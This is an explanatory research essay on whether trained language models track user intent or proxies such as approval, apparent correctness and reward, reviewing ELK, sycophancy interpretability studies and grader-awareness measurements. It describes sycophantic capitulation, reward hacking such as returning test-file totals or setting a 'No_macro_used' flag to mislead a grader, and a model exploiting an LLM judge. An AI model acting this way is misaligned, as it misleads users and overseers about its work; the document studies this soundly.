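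In a language model, the simulator may not have to learn its largest part from scratch. Pretraining has already produced a detailed model of how people reason and what they say, and a reporter can reuse it. Christiano and colleagues consider such reuse almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together. In the notation used earlier, the length $K$ of the simulator's description may be large from scratch but small given the pretrained model $m$. This is Wentworth's argument about human values, applied to a proxy.

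Christiano treated this reuse as the main problem in an earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021). He wanted to change the learning process so that it was no longer strongly biased towards predicting human answers. Part of his idea was to offset the complexity that honest answering added by using it to narrow down the possible models of humans, so that less complexity was needed to specify one. The later report concentrates on a simulator that models people without any help from the predictor. This case is harder because such a simulator can still be simpler than the translator after developers have blocked the reuse.

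These examples don't establish that the simulator usually wins. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in every case, so they would reject a method over a single conceivable failure. They thought large language models might mostly use human concepts, but that some of their processing might be quite alien. If the concepts are mostly human, the translation is short, and the growth that favours the simulator in the Game of Life doesn't occur. That seems a reasonable hope for a question about gas bills, because the model's training text already uses the words people use to ask it. The hope is weaker when a question concerns something the model has worked out but no person has put into words.

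### Raters' mistakes

The two reporters have the same loss only if people label the examples correctly. When a person mislabels an example, the label is still $H(o(z))$, so the simulator matches it and the translator is penalised.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human feedback in general. Raters make errors that are regular, predictable and easy to describe. The best predictor of their answers is therefore a psychological concept that includes the errors and gives a higher score to outputs that exploit them. A model that learns this feedback well ends up with an inaccurate description of what people want. Yudkowsky regards this as a fact about the environment rather than the learner, so a better learning algorithm wouldn't avoid the problem and would probably find the errors sooner.

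How many mistakes does it take? Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. An intended concept that is easier to learn may survive more errors than that. Suppose a learner picks whichever concept gives the shortest complete description of $n$ labels, counting both the concept and a list of the labels it gets wrong. Let $a$ be a concept of approval that predicts every label, and $i$ the intended concept, which gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong. The learner picks the intended concept if

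$$K(i \mid m) + n\,h(e) < K(a \mid m), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

where $n\,h(e)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to list the exceptions. For one mistake in 10,000 labels, the list takes about 15 bits. For 100 mistakes it takes about 800. An intended concept with a description 100 bits shorter than that of approval would win in the first case and lose in the second. The list grows with the number of labels, which is why more marks from the same raters can close Wentworth's window.

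Neural networks don't literally minimise this sum, and fine-tuning usually stops long before a model predicts its raters perfectly. But the formula shows that, to favour the intended concept, pretraining would have to make its description shorter than that of approval by more than the length needed to describe the raters' mistakes.

### Four proxies

"Approval" loosely names several concepts that depart from the user's intent in different circumstances. Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program that adds up working hours from staff start and finish times. The totals for night shifts are wrong because the program mishandles finish times after midnight, but the user thinks rounding is the cause.

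| Concept the model acts on | Repair it offers | When it departs from intent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants to hear | Agrees about the rounding and changes it | The user is mistaken or hopes for a particular answer |
| What the rater will approve | Adds the comments and clear variable names on the rater's checklist, and leaves night shifts alone | The rater lacks time or knowledge, or has standards that the user doesn't share |
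| What looks correct | Adds a tidy section for shifts past midnight that still miscounts some of them | The mistakes are hard to see in the answer itself |
| What yields reward | Returns the totals listed in the test file without calculating anything | The scoring process accepts something that the developers didn't want |

The user and the rater are often different people, so the concepts in the top two rows can conflict. A rater who knows about the midnight problem will mark down the answer that agrees with the user. Training against sycophancy can therefore strengthen a model's reliance on the rater's approval, and a test for flattery would show only that the model flatters users less.

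"What looks correct" means what would seem sound to a reader who doesn't check closely, so it doesn't depend on any particular person. A model can learn this concept from textbooks, company reports and fraudulent prospectuses. The human simulator is close to it, since it predicts what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Approval also depends on what the person values, so a rater may accept that a summary is accurate and still mark it down for being blunt.

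Reward usually coincides with approval when a person assigns it, but it can differ from both approval and intent. An automatic test would pass the copied totals, for example, even though a rater who noticed the copying would reject them. MIRI worries about an extreme case in which a powerful AI raises its reward by deceiving the people who issue it, or by replacing them with something else that issues it. Højmark and colleagues point out that what yields reward also becomes undefined when no grader is present. The concepts in the other rows still apply then, because there is still a user, a reader or an imaginable rater.

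A model can also earn reward without having any of these concepts. If raters favour long explanations, it may simply learn to write long explanations. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. If a new rater prefers short explanations, a model that tracks approval can switch as soon as it learns this, while a model with a fixed habit will keep writing long ones until further training corrects it. Pretraining matters most for the model that tracks approval, because it supplies much of the knowledge of people that such tracking requires.

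The same model may use different concepts in different settings. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasons about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. A conflict example in one setting would then be weak evidence of which concept the model uses in the other.

### Are intent and approval equally natural?

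Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI claim that the user, the grader and the developer are all natural abstractions. They argue that any capably trained model has strong reason to represent each of them, because it talks to the user, the grader assigns its reward and the developer shapes it. They expect these representations to become sharper as models grow more capable.

The claim that pretraining supplies concepts of approval just as readily is a premise of the research, not a finding. The experiments change what a model believes each party prefers, which works only if the model's concept of that party matches the experiments' description. The claim also concerns models that have been trained with a grader. A model fresh from pretraining has never received a reward, though its training text describes examiners, inspectors and the training of neural networks. Pretraining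 probably supplies a general concept of being judged, which reinforcement learning then ties to a specific grader.

If intent and approval are both natural concepts, it matters which is more natural. Charlie Steiner argued in *Take 4* (2022) that having too many natural abstractions could cause as much trouble as having too few. People use many concepts to talk about one another, and more than one of them is called "human values". If any of these is natural, nearly all of them may be, perhaps with a continuum in between. Developers would then have to choose their examples more carefully, because the structure of the world would rule out most of the wrong concepts but not all of them.

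*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural when efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly and a good model of the world represents it more simply. An AI should then use the most natural concept in the cluster. But the reply also guesses that this concept isn't quite the set of values we would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue. As a commenter noted, that sounds like the same problem the reply was meant to resolve.

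Approval is closer than intent to what a model can observe. Star ratings, exam marks and upvotes appear in the text itself, while readers usually have to infer what someone wanted. Similarly, in the diamond vault example, Christiano and colleagues note that the human simulator would work with many different predictors, because it needs only their predicted footage. A translator fits the internal variables of one predictor and produces gibberish if someone rearranges them. A concept that many learners can use in the same form has at least one mark of a natural abstraction.

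Hidden things can be natural abstractions too. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence of a tree species, which nobody can see from a distance. All trees of the species share roughly the same sequence, so it carries information about trees that are far apart, and biologists had a concept of it long before they could read it. A person's intent is similarly hidden, but it influences their request, their follow-up questions, their complaints and what they do with the answer.

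The best argument for intent is that it helps with many different predictions, as a natural abstraction should. In the earlier example of the council officer deciding whether to buy boiler controls, knowing what the officer wants helps to predict which pages they will turn to, whether the summary will annoy them and whether they will buy the controls. Knowing what a rater with ninety seconds will approve helps to predict only one mark. The officer's intent is therefore a more natural abstraction than this particular rater's approval. It would also stay the same if a different rater, with different preferences, marked the summary.

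A model can have a general concept of approval that applies to whoever is judging. This concept would help it predict how examiners, editors, juries and managers respond, so it may be about as broad as "what this person wants", which can also apply to anyone. At this level of generality, neither concept is clearly more natural.

Intent may still be simpler, because it is often a component of approval. People tend to approve of what seems to give them what they want, so a model could predict their approval by combining what they want with what they can see and the mistakes they tend to make. A concept of approval built this way takes longer to describe than intent alone. But a model that has read millions of reviews may have learned to predict ratings directly from tone and layout, and that shortcut could be simpler than any concept of what the reviewers wanted.

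Approval also has more versions that could fit the training labels. In one of the schemes that Christiano and colleagues consider, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer and then supplies the correct label. Suppose the camera has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, and the observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong, which seems to favour the translator. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who would check all hundred flaws, will get it right. If AI assistants then teach the operator about flaws that no unaided person would find, a reporter that simulates a person with the same assistance may still fit the labels.

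The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar workaround. One proposal was to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, on the theory that a simulator's answers would be too uniform. But a simulator could pass this test by picking at random among the situations consistent with the footage.

Intent has variants as well. The officer wants a summary, a good decision about the controls and perhaps lower bills for the council in ten years, and these could call for different answers. But the labels came from somebody's judgement, so some version of approval matches every label, including the mistaken ones, and no version of intent does.

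That advantage depends on how many blind spots the raters share. If the labels come from many people with different blind spots, and the prompt doesn't show who will judge the answer, mistakes peculiar to one rater act like random errors. Only mistakes that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, still favour approval.

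## Do language models separate what is true from what the user wants to hear?

Researchers can use sycophancy to test some of these claims. Suppose a user states something false and the model agrees, even though it gives the right answer when the user offers no opinion. The user's claim may have replaced the correct answer inside the model, or the model may represent both and output the wrong one. In the second case, researchers should be able to find separate representations of the claim and the correct answer in the model's activations, and change one without changing the other.

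### True and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran this test with sums and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In one prompt, a user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks for the model's answer. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved under a neutral prompt, so ignorance couldn't explain a wrong answer. Each reply then falls into one cell of a grid:

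| | The answer is correct | The answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's claim | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user's claim | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Some replies also contained exaggerated praise, such as "You are brilliant". The researchers treated this sycophantic praise as a separate behaviour, whether or not the user's claim was true.

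They computed a direction for each behaviour as a difference in means, like the refusal direction in the earlier example:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the end of the sentence, $D^+$ is the set of examples with the behaviour and $D^-$ is the set without it. Projecting a new activation onto $w$ gives a score. Researchers usually judge the score by its AUC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

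In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. (A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles.) The activations there mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. The two directions began to diverge around layer 10, reached a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly realigned from layer 30 onwards. In the middle layers, each direction identified its own kind of agreement with an AUC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

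Steering also largely separated the three behaviours. When the researchers added the sycophantic direction to the activations of Qwen3-30B, the rate of sycophantic agreement changed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points with a side effect of 7.9 points. The effects were also weaker, though still selective, on questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver Airport. Without steering, the model agreed with the user's misinformation in about half of its answers to those questions.

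These results don't require a dedicated representation of sycophancy. Suppose the later layers carry only two relevant components, at right angles to each other: $A$, which is present when the answer matches the user's claim, and $T$, which is present when the answer is true. If all four cells of the grid hold equally many examples, the difference in means gives a sycophantic direction proportional to $A - T$ and a genuine one proportional to $A + T$. The cosine between them is

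$$\frac{|A|^2 - |T|^2}{|A|^2 + |T|^2}$$

This is close to 1 when $T$ is very small, as it may be in early layers, and falls to 0.07 when $T$ is about 93% as long as $A$. The two components could also explain the steering. When $A - T$ is added, both components push the model towards a false claim, but for a true claim they push in opposite directions, so genuine agreement changes little.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the activations distinguish true answers from false ones even when both agree with the user. But a model could pass this test without any concept of what the user would like to hear, just by detecting that an answer matches what the user said.

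### Facts and opinions

On matters of opinion there is no correct answer to suppress. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, used this to ask whether giving in on facts and giving in on opinions have the same representation. In their factual conversations, a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In their opinion conversations, a user states a strong view and the assistant stays neutral. The user then pushes back, and the model under study writes the next reply, in which it either gives in or holds its position. The researchers trained a linear probe on each kind of conversation and tested it on both:

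| Model | Probe trained on | AUC on factual sycophancy | AUC on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The probes transfer well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. The steering directions follow the same pattern, with a cosine between the factual and opinion directions of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, either direction strongly changed both kinds of sycophancy. In Llama, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19. Steering Llama with two separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

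Gemma's shared direction can't simply mark false answers, because it also works in cases where nothing is false. It looks more like a general representation of giving in to the user. But Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had written its concession, so the probe may partly detect the wording. Wording does seem to matter, since *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that, of several ways to build a sycophancy direction, the best for steering used replies with an added phrase such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake."

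Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B system prompts describing three agreeable personas: one that wants harmony, one that flatters to win approval, and one that fears conflict. They ran each persona through the same 948 socially awkward situations. The replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier given only the text reached 57.8% accuracy, but the activations fell into perfectly separate groups.

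The approval-seeking persona is the closest of the three to the proxies discussed earlier, so it would matter if the model represented it distinctly. But perfect separation is easy to get when each group has its own system prompt, because the activations also carry information about the prompt. When Jain and colleagues removed the personas and relied on the situations alone, a probe still reached 96.7%, though they acknowledge that this could reflect regularities in the text of the situations. The model can respond to the approval-seeking directions but doesn't depend on them. Adding them to a neutral run recovered nearly all of that persona's behaviour, but deleting them from a sycophantic run disrupted the behaviour by less than 7%.

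### How a stated opinion changes the answer

A direction computed from finished replies gives little information about what caused them. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced the cause through attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice science questions with and without a stated opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, that head had been carrying some of the opinion's influence.

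The stated opinion began to affect the last token at around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer at layer 17, and it biased which answer the model retrieved. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. On questions where the stated opinion had always flipped the answer, replacing the output of four heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

These heads do more than copy a letter, since largely the same heads were involved when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it. But they don't seem to contain the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues transplanted a head's output into an unrelated question, the probability of the original wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as it did for the heads that retrieve answers. The opinion heads appear to hold something like a pointer to the option the user suggested,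 which works only in the prompt it came from.

When the user just asked "Are you sure?" without naming an option, only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Several of the others encoded the model's own first answer, which suggests that they work by suppressing it. The model can therefore drop a correct answer without representing any answer that the user would prefer.

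Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same kind of challenge in two smaller models. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the activations at layer 15 detected sycophantic reversals with 99.6% accuracy, but steering at that level had little effect on them. Steering selected attention heads worked better, reducing the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the improvement in Llama may not be specific to sycophancy, because steering the same heads in random directions also lowered the rate, to 42.7%.

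Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier research. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate, but it still reversed its answers under pressure about as often. Steering it away from sycophancy reduced the reversals. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.22, so they are related but mostly distinct. This is some of the better evidence that whether a model represents the truth is separate from whether it maintains a true answer under pressure. It also suggests that making a model more accurate won't necessarily make it less sycophantic.

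Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for the point where a model commits to a user's wrong suggestion. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that cause this commitment. Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before each sentence in the reasoning and 20 from just after it, and counted the sentence as an anchor if it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one case, a user asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates and suggested tidal waves, mentioning that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model was heading for the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until it wrote a sentence that mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion.

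Across four models, probes were 74–85% accurate at distinguishing these anchors from sentences that led to a correct answer. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, accuracy was much lower, at 55–68%. The models had already read the user's suggestion by then, so most of the signal that they would give in to it developed as they reasoned. A classifier that used only the words of each sentence matched or beat the probe in two of the four models when the threshold for what counts as an anchor was lowered. In those two models, the probe may add little to reading the reasoning.

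### From someone's opinion to someone's wishes

Before researchers studied sycophancy in this way, they had found that a probe meant to detect truth can detect someone's opinion instead. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for finding truth in activations without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give one a probability near 1 and the other near 0. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that features other than truth also satisfy this condition. If a prompt mentions that Alice thinks a film review is positive, then "Alice would agree" holds for exactly one statement in each pair, just as "true" does. When they added such opinions to their prompts, the probes often detected Alice's view instead of the review's actual tone.

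In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. Probes trained on the Alice prompts mostly still found the correct answer on the Bob prompts. These models had to learn both sets of answers, so the experiment shows that a network can encode the correct answer while outputting a wrong one. It doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces this behavior.

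Other researchers have found representations of users and story characters in language models. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations. That same year, Wentao Zhu and colleagues used probes to recover what a character in a story believes, separately from what is true in the story. Representations like these contain much of the information required to infer what someone would like to hear.

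What people believe can be the opposite of what they want to hear. A patient who writes "I think this lump is cancer" probably hopes that it isn't. A model that goes along with stated beliefs would agree with the patient, while one that says what people want to hear would offer reassurance. When a user asserts that the answer is B, both tendencies lead to the same reply. Most of the experiments above use assertions of this kind, so their results don't show which tendency the model has.

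A model with a general concept of what a user wants to hear should be able to apply it when the user only hints. The council officer who mentions having campaigned for the boiler controls hasn't claimed that they work, but it is easy to guess which summary the officer would welcome. The concept should also cover both flattery and agreement, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement hardly overlap, which is evidence against a single concept. Gemma's shared direction for facts and opinions is more favourable to the idea, but that result covers only one model and only giving in under pressure.

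### What base models contribute

These studies mainly used fine-tuned models, so rewards for agreement could have created the behavior they found. Learning what pretraining contributes requires testing base models. Ethan Perez and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2022, in which a user gives a short biography that reveals their views and then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The model often has to infer which answer the user would welcome, so this is a closer test of telling users what they want to hear than a prompt that simply states "I think the answer is B".

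*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises conflicting results on whether pretrained models are sycophantic. Perez's team found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's views, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Jerry Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's base PaLM models with 62 billion or more parameters, and instruction tuning strengthened it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023, they showed little or no sycophancy.

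*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open model families through training and found that the base model always scored lowest on tests like Perez's, although some of its responses were malformed. But the base models often abandoned correct answers and tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. Emotional validation rose sharply only with supervised fine-tuning.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, examined the internals of the base models as well. They inserted misleading cues into multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched from the correct answer to the one the cue favoured. Llama-3.1-8B did this 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after fine-tuning. The figures for Gemma-2-9B were 62 and about 5,220.

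A base model that rarely switches provides too few examples to train a probe on, so the researchers used labels from the fine-tuned model. They ran the prompts on which that model had switched or resisted through the base model and checked whether its activations distinguished the two groups. To account for differences in question difficulty, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. The remaining AUC difference averaged only 0.03 for most cues, but was 0.17 when the user suggested an answer. This suggests that the base models contained some trace of susceptibility to the user's suggestions in particular, though it was weaker than in the fine-tuned models and pointed in a largely different direction.

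Counting switched answers can hide a good deal of influence, as Yao and colleagues point out. They measured how far a model's own answer $\hat a$ is ahead of the suggested answer $x$ in log-probability, before and after the suggestion $s$:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s)$$

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers. A model with a gap of 3 will keep its answer after a push of 2, while a model with a gap of 1 may switch after a push of 1.5. A count of changed answers can therefore include the second model but miss the first, even though the first was influenced more.

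With this measure, all four base models tested deferred to claims in the prompt. They also ranked sources in the same order as their fine-tuned versions did, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable person's. The tendency to give in during a conversation came largely from fine-tuning. When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models largely kept their answers. Every fine-tuned version dropped its answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them.

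The deference in base models may be a reasonable use of evidence rather than sycophancy. In most text, an answer that somebody states is more likely to be correct than one picked at random, and a professor's answer is more likely still, so a model that only tried to predict the right answer would give weight to both. This explanation fits the fine-tuned models less well. When the user named an alternative, most of them abandoned confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones, whereas a model weighing evidence would need more of it to abandon a confident answer. In some of Yao and colleagues' prompts, the user hopes that an answer is right instead of believing it. A hope provides no evidence about the answer, so these prompts are well suited to separating the two explanations.

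When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the ten main opinion heads were already among the top ten. Fine-tuning more than doubled the average effect of these heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means that replacing the head fully restores the correct answer. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. A usable sycophancy direction may form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted one from a checkpoint trained on only 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the model's eventual pretraining data, and this direction increased sycophancy in a target model.

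*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the most extensive study of this kind, covers 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Huang and Cai showed each model a short moral account, wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, and had the user object. In most histories, models were already yielding to the objection before the later stages of training began. Fine-tuning then shifted average yielding up or down, typically by about 0.11 on a probability scale.

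This seems to contradict the finding that base models keep their answers under a bare objection. But the objection in Huang and Cai's main measure states the opposite verdict, so the models could have yielded largely because they defer to stated claims. The models were also defending verdicts that someone else had written, including some they would never have given.

A modern base model may have picked up some sycophancy from conversations with assistants, so it isn't always a good guide to what ordinary human writing teaches. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion initially raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24 more than a neutral remark did. This difference rose to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after the developers added instruction-style data, before fine-tuning began. Qwen2.5-7B was the only base model in Gupta and colleagues' study that followed cues as readily as a fine-tuned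 model, and its pretraining data included synthetic text from earlier fine-tuned models. Neither study isolates the cause of the sycophancy it measured.

Pretraining seems to supply most of the information involved: which answer is correct, which one the user named and how reliable the user is. Later training has more influence on when the model gives in to the user. It may do this partly by selecting among answers the base model already gives. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that preference training increases sycophancy when the base model's high-reward answers are disproportionately sycophantic. Huang and Cai tested whether an earlier checkpoint could predict which questions a released model would yield on, beyond what could be predicted from its behaviour without pressure. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, base models had a median score of 0.03. For six released models,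 the checkpoint from the model's own preference training scored 0.85–0.98. Some models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept much more of the base model's pattern of yielding.

In one of the moral accounts, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user objected to the planted verdict, the probability that Hermes-3 would change it rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's fine-tuned version of the same Llama base model, the probability rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

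## Do models represent the process that grades them?

In most of the sycophancy experiments, the user's opinion was in the prompt, so the model only had to read it. A model usually can't see its grader, and in reinforcement learning it never reads the scores its answers receive. To act on "what the grader will approve", it has to infer that there is a grader and guess what it rewards. Højmark and colleagues note that training checkpoints of several frontier models have reasoned about this in writing, without special prompting. A model could also represent its grader without writing about it, and researchers would then have to look for that representation in its activations.

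The most detailed measurements of this kind are in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. A system card describes the tests a developer ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's main tool was the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text.

### Turning activations into text

A linear probe finds only what researchers have thought to look for, because they first have to collect labelled examples of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no such labels. It uses two networks, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a single activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and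 tries to recover the activation. If its attempt is $R(z)$, training the two networks together reduces the average of

$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

A description must carry information about the activation to lower this error, but it doesn't have to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both networks on summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries to describe what a language model might be attending to at the end of each snippet. After this warm-up, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to 60–80%.

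In one of their experiments, a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. Adding that line changed the model's answers from always odd to almost always even. The model never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the verbaliser's descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. This produced more odd answers than adding a random direction did, so the descriptions had captured something the answer depended on. The behaviour was fragile, as it varied with the size of the reward and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

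The verbaliser also produces false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about general themes were right more often than its claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the passage. They had no such record of how a model represents its own situation, so they tested descriptions of that indirectly, using the related case of a model that represents its situation as a test. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on test prompts than in real use. They also mentioned it more often when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of a test, and less often when they steered it away.

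### Graders in coding tasks

For the grader measurements, Anthropic looked at the environments in which the model learned to code. Each environment combines a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Anthropic studied a different version of the model than it released, and warns that results for the released model could differ significantly.

The researchers took 50 random tokens that the model had written in each episode (one attempt at a task). They ran the verbaliser on each token and looked for descriptions that mentioned a grader. A Claude model then reviewed these descriptions alongside a summary of the episode and judged whether the model was aware of a grader without saying so. It also classified the awareness as nominal, a background belief that something will score the work, or exploitative, where the model considers how the grader will interpret what it does.

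Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of the exploitative kind from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task instructions ruled out macros, but the model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The verbaliser described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model wrote nothing about a grader.

Most of the awareness in Mythos 5 was nominal. Both nominal and exploitative awareness were much more common in environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for grader hacking, where a model might earn extra reward by exploiting a language-model grader. Exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. This pattern makes sense if awareness of a grader helps a model earn reward, since presentation can sway a language model that judges conduct but not a unit test.

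Because the verbaliser can invent content, Anthropic checked its results against simple directions in the activations. Anthropic recorded the activation at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared it with the activations for longer versions. These added that this was a training episode, that the code would be graded on its correctness or style, or that the Assistant was exploiting an LLM judge. Activations from the high-risk environments lay closer to the resulting directions than those from the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, activations from the episodes that the verbaliser had flagged lay closer than the rest. The verbaliser is therefore unlikely to have just made the graders up. But code that merely looks like an exercise might produce both results, even if the model represents nothing specific about who will score it.

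Anthropic could not measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large fixed set of features with only a few active at a time. Anthropic suggests that the autoencoders may have no feature for something as composite as being graded, or that its procedure for interpreting features may have missed it.

Both kinds of awareness increased during training in the high-risk environments, nominal awareness more than exploitative awareness. Anthropic also monitored the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines that the task didn't contain. This monitor flagged far fewer episodes, but the share it flagged also rose. The verbaliser's errors can't explain that rise.

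### Steering away from the grader

To test whether the representation affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from it in a sample of high-risk environments. It used three directions built from phrases like those above, at a strength low enough to leave output quality almost unchanged. It then counted how often the model flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Steering made these habits less common and lowered the reward for behaviour. The reward fell most with the direction built from the most specific phrase, which described a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge.

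These habits make work easier to approve without making it better, like a recommendation that a summariser adds because it is on the rater's checklist. The experiment is good evidence that representations of grading contribute to the habits, though the result for the most effective direction may overstate the effect. The phrase for that direction mentions style, so steering against it might make the model write more plainly without changing any belief about a grader. The other two phrases mention only grading and an LLM judge, so any effect they had is harder to explain this way.

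Steering mainly affected presentation. Anthropic saw little change in the content or implementation of the solutions, though it didn't measure this. It also saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic gives two reasons why grader awareness could matter. Behaviour rewarded in training may fail to carry over to ordinary use, where the model doesn't expect a grader. Training may also give the model a general tendency to meet success criteria in ways that violate the spirit of the task. The steering results provide evidence about the first possibility. Anthropic has no direct evidence about the second, but could test it by steering towards grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behaviour. It argues that its alignment tests should have revealed such a tendency, unless they were unrepresentative or the model recognised them as tests.

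### From training to deployment

If the habits depend on grader awareness, they should weaken where the model doesn't expect a grader. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of the model's use inside the company. But those transcripts differ from training in many other ways, so Anthropic also made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but measured awareness dropped only modestly.

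Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also influence the habits. For example, the model may have learned to write in a certain way for prompts with a certain format, which requires no concept of a grader. The measure may also be too coarse to detect a real drop. Suppose an episode counts as aware if at least one of 50 tokens is flagged as reflecting a grader. If the share of such tokens halves from 10% to 5%, the share of episodes counted as aware falls only from 99% to 92%.

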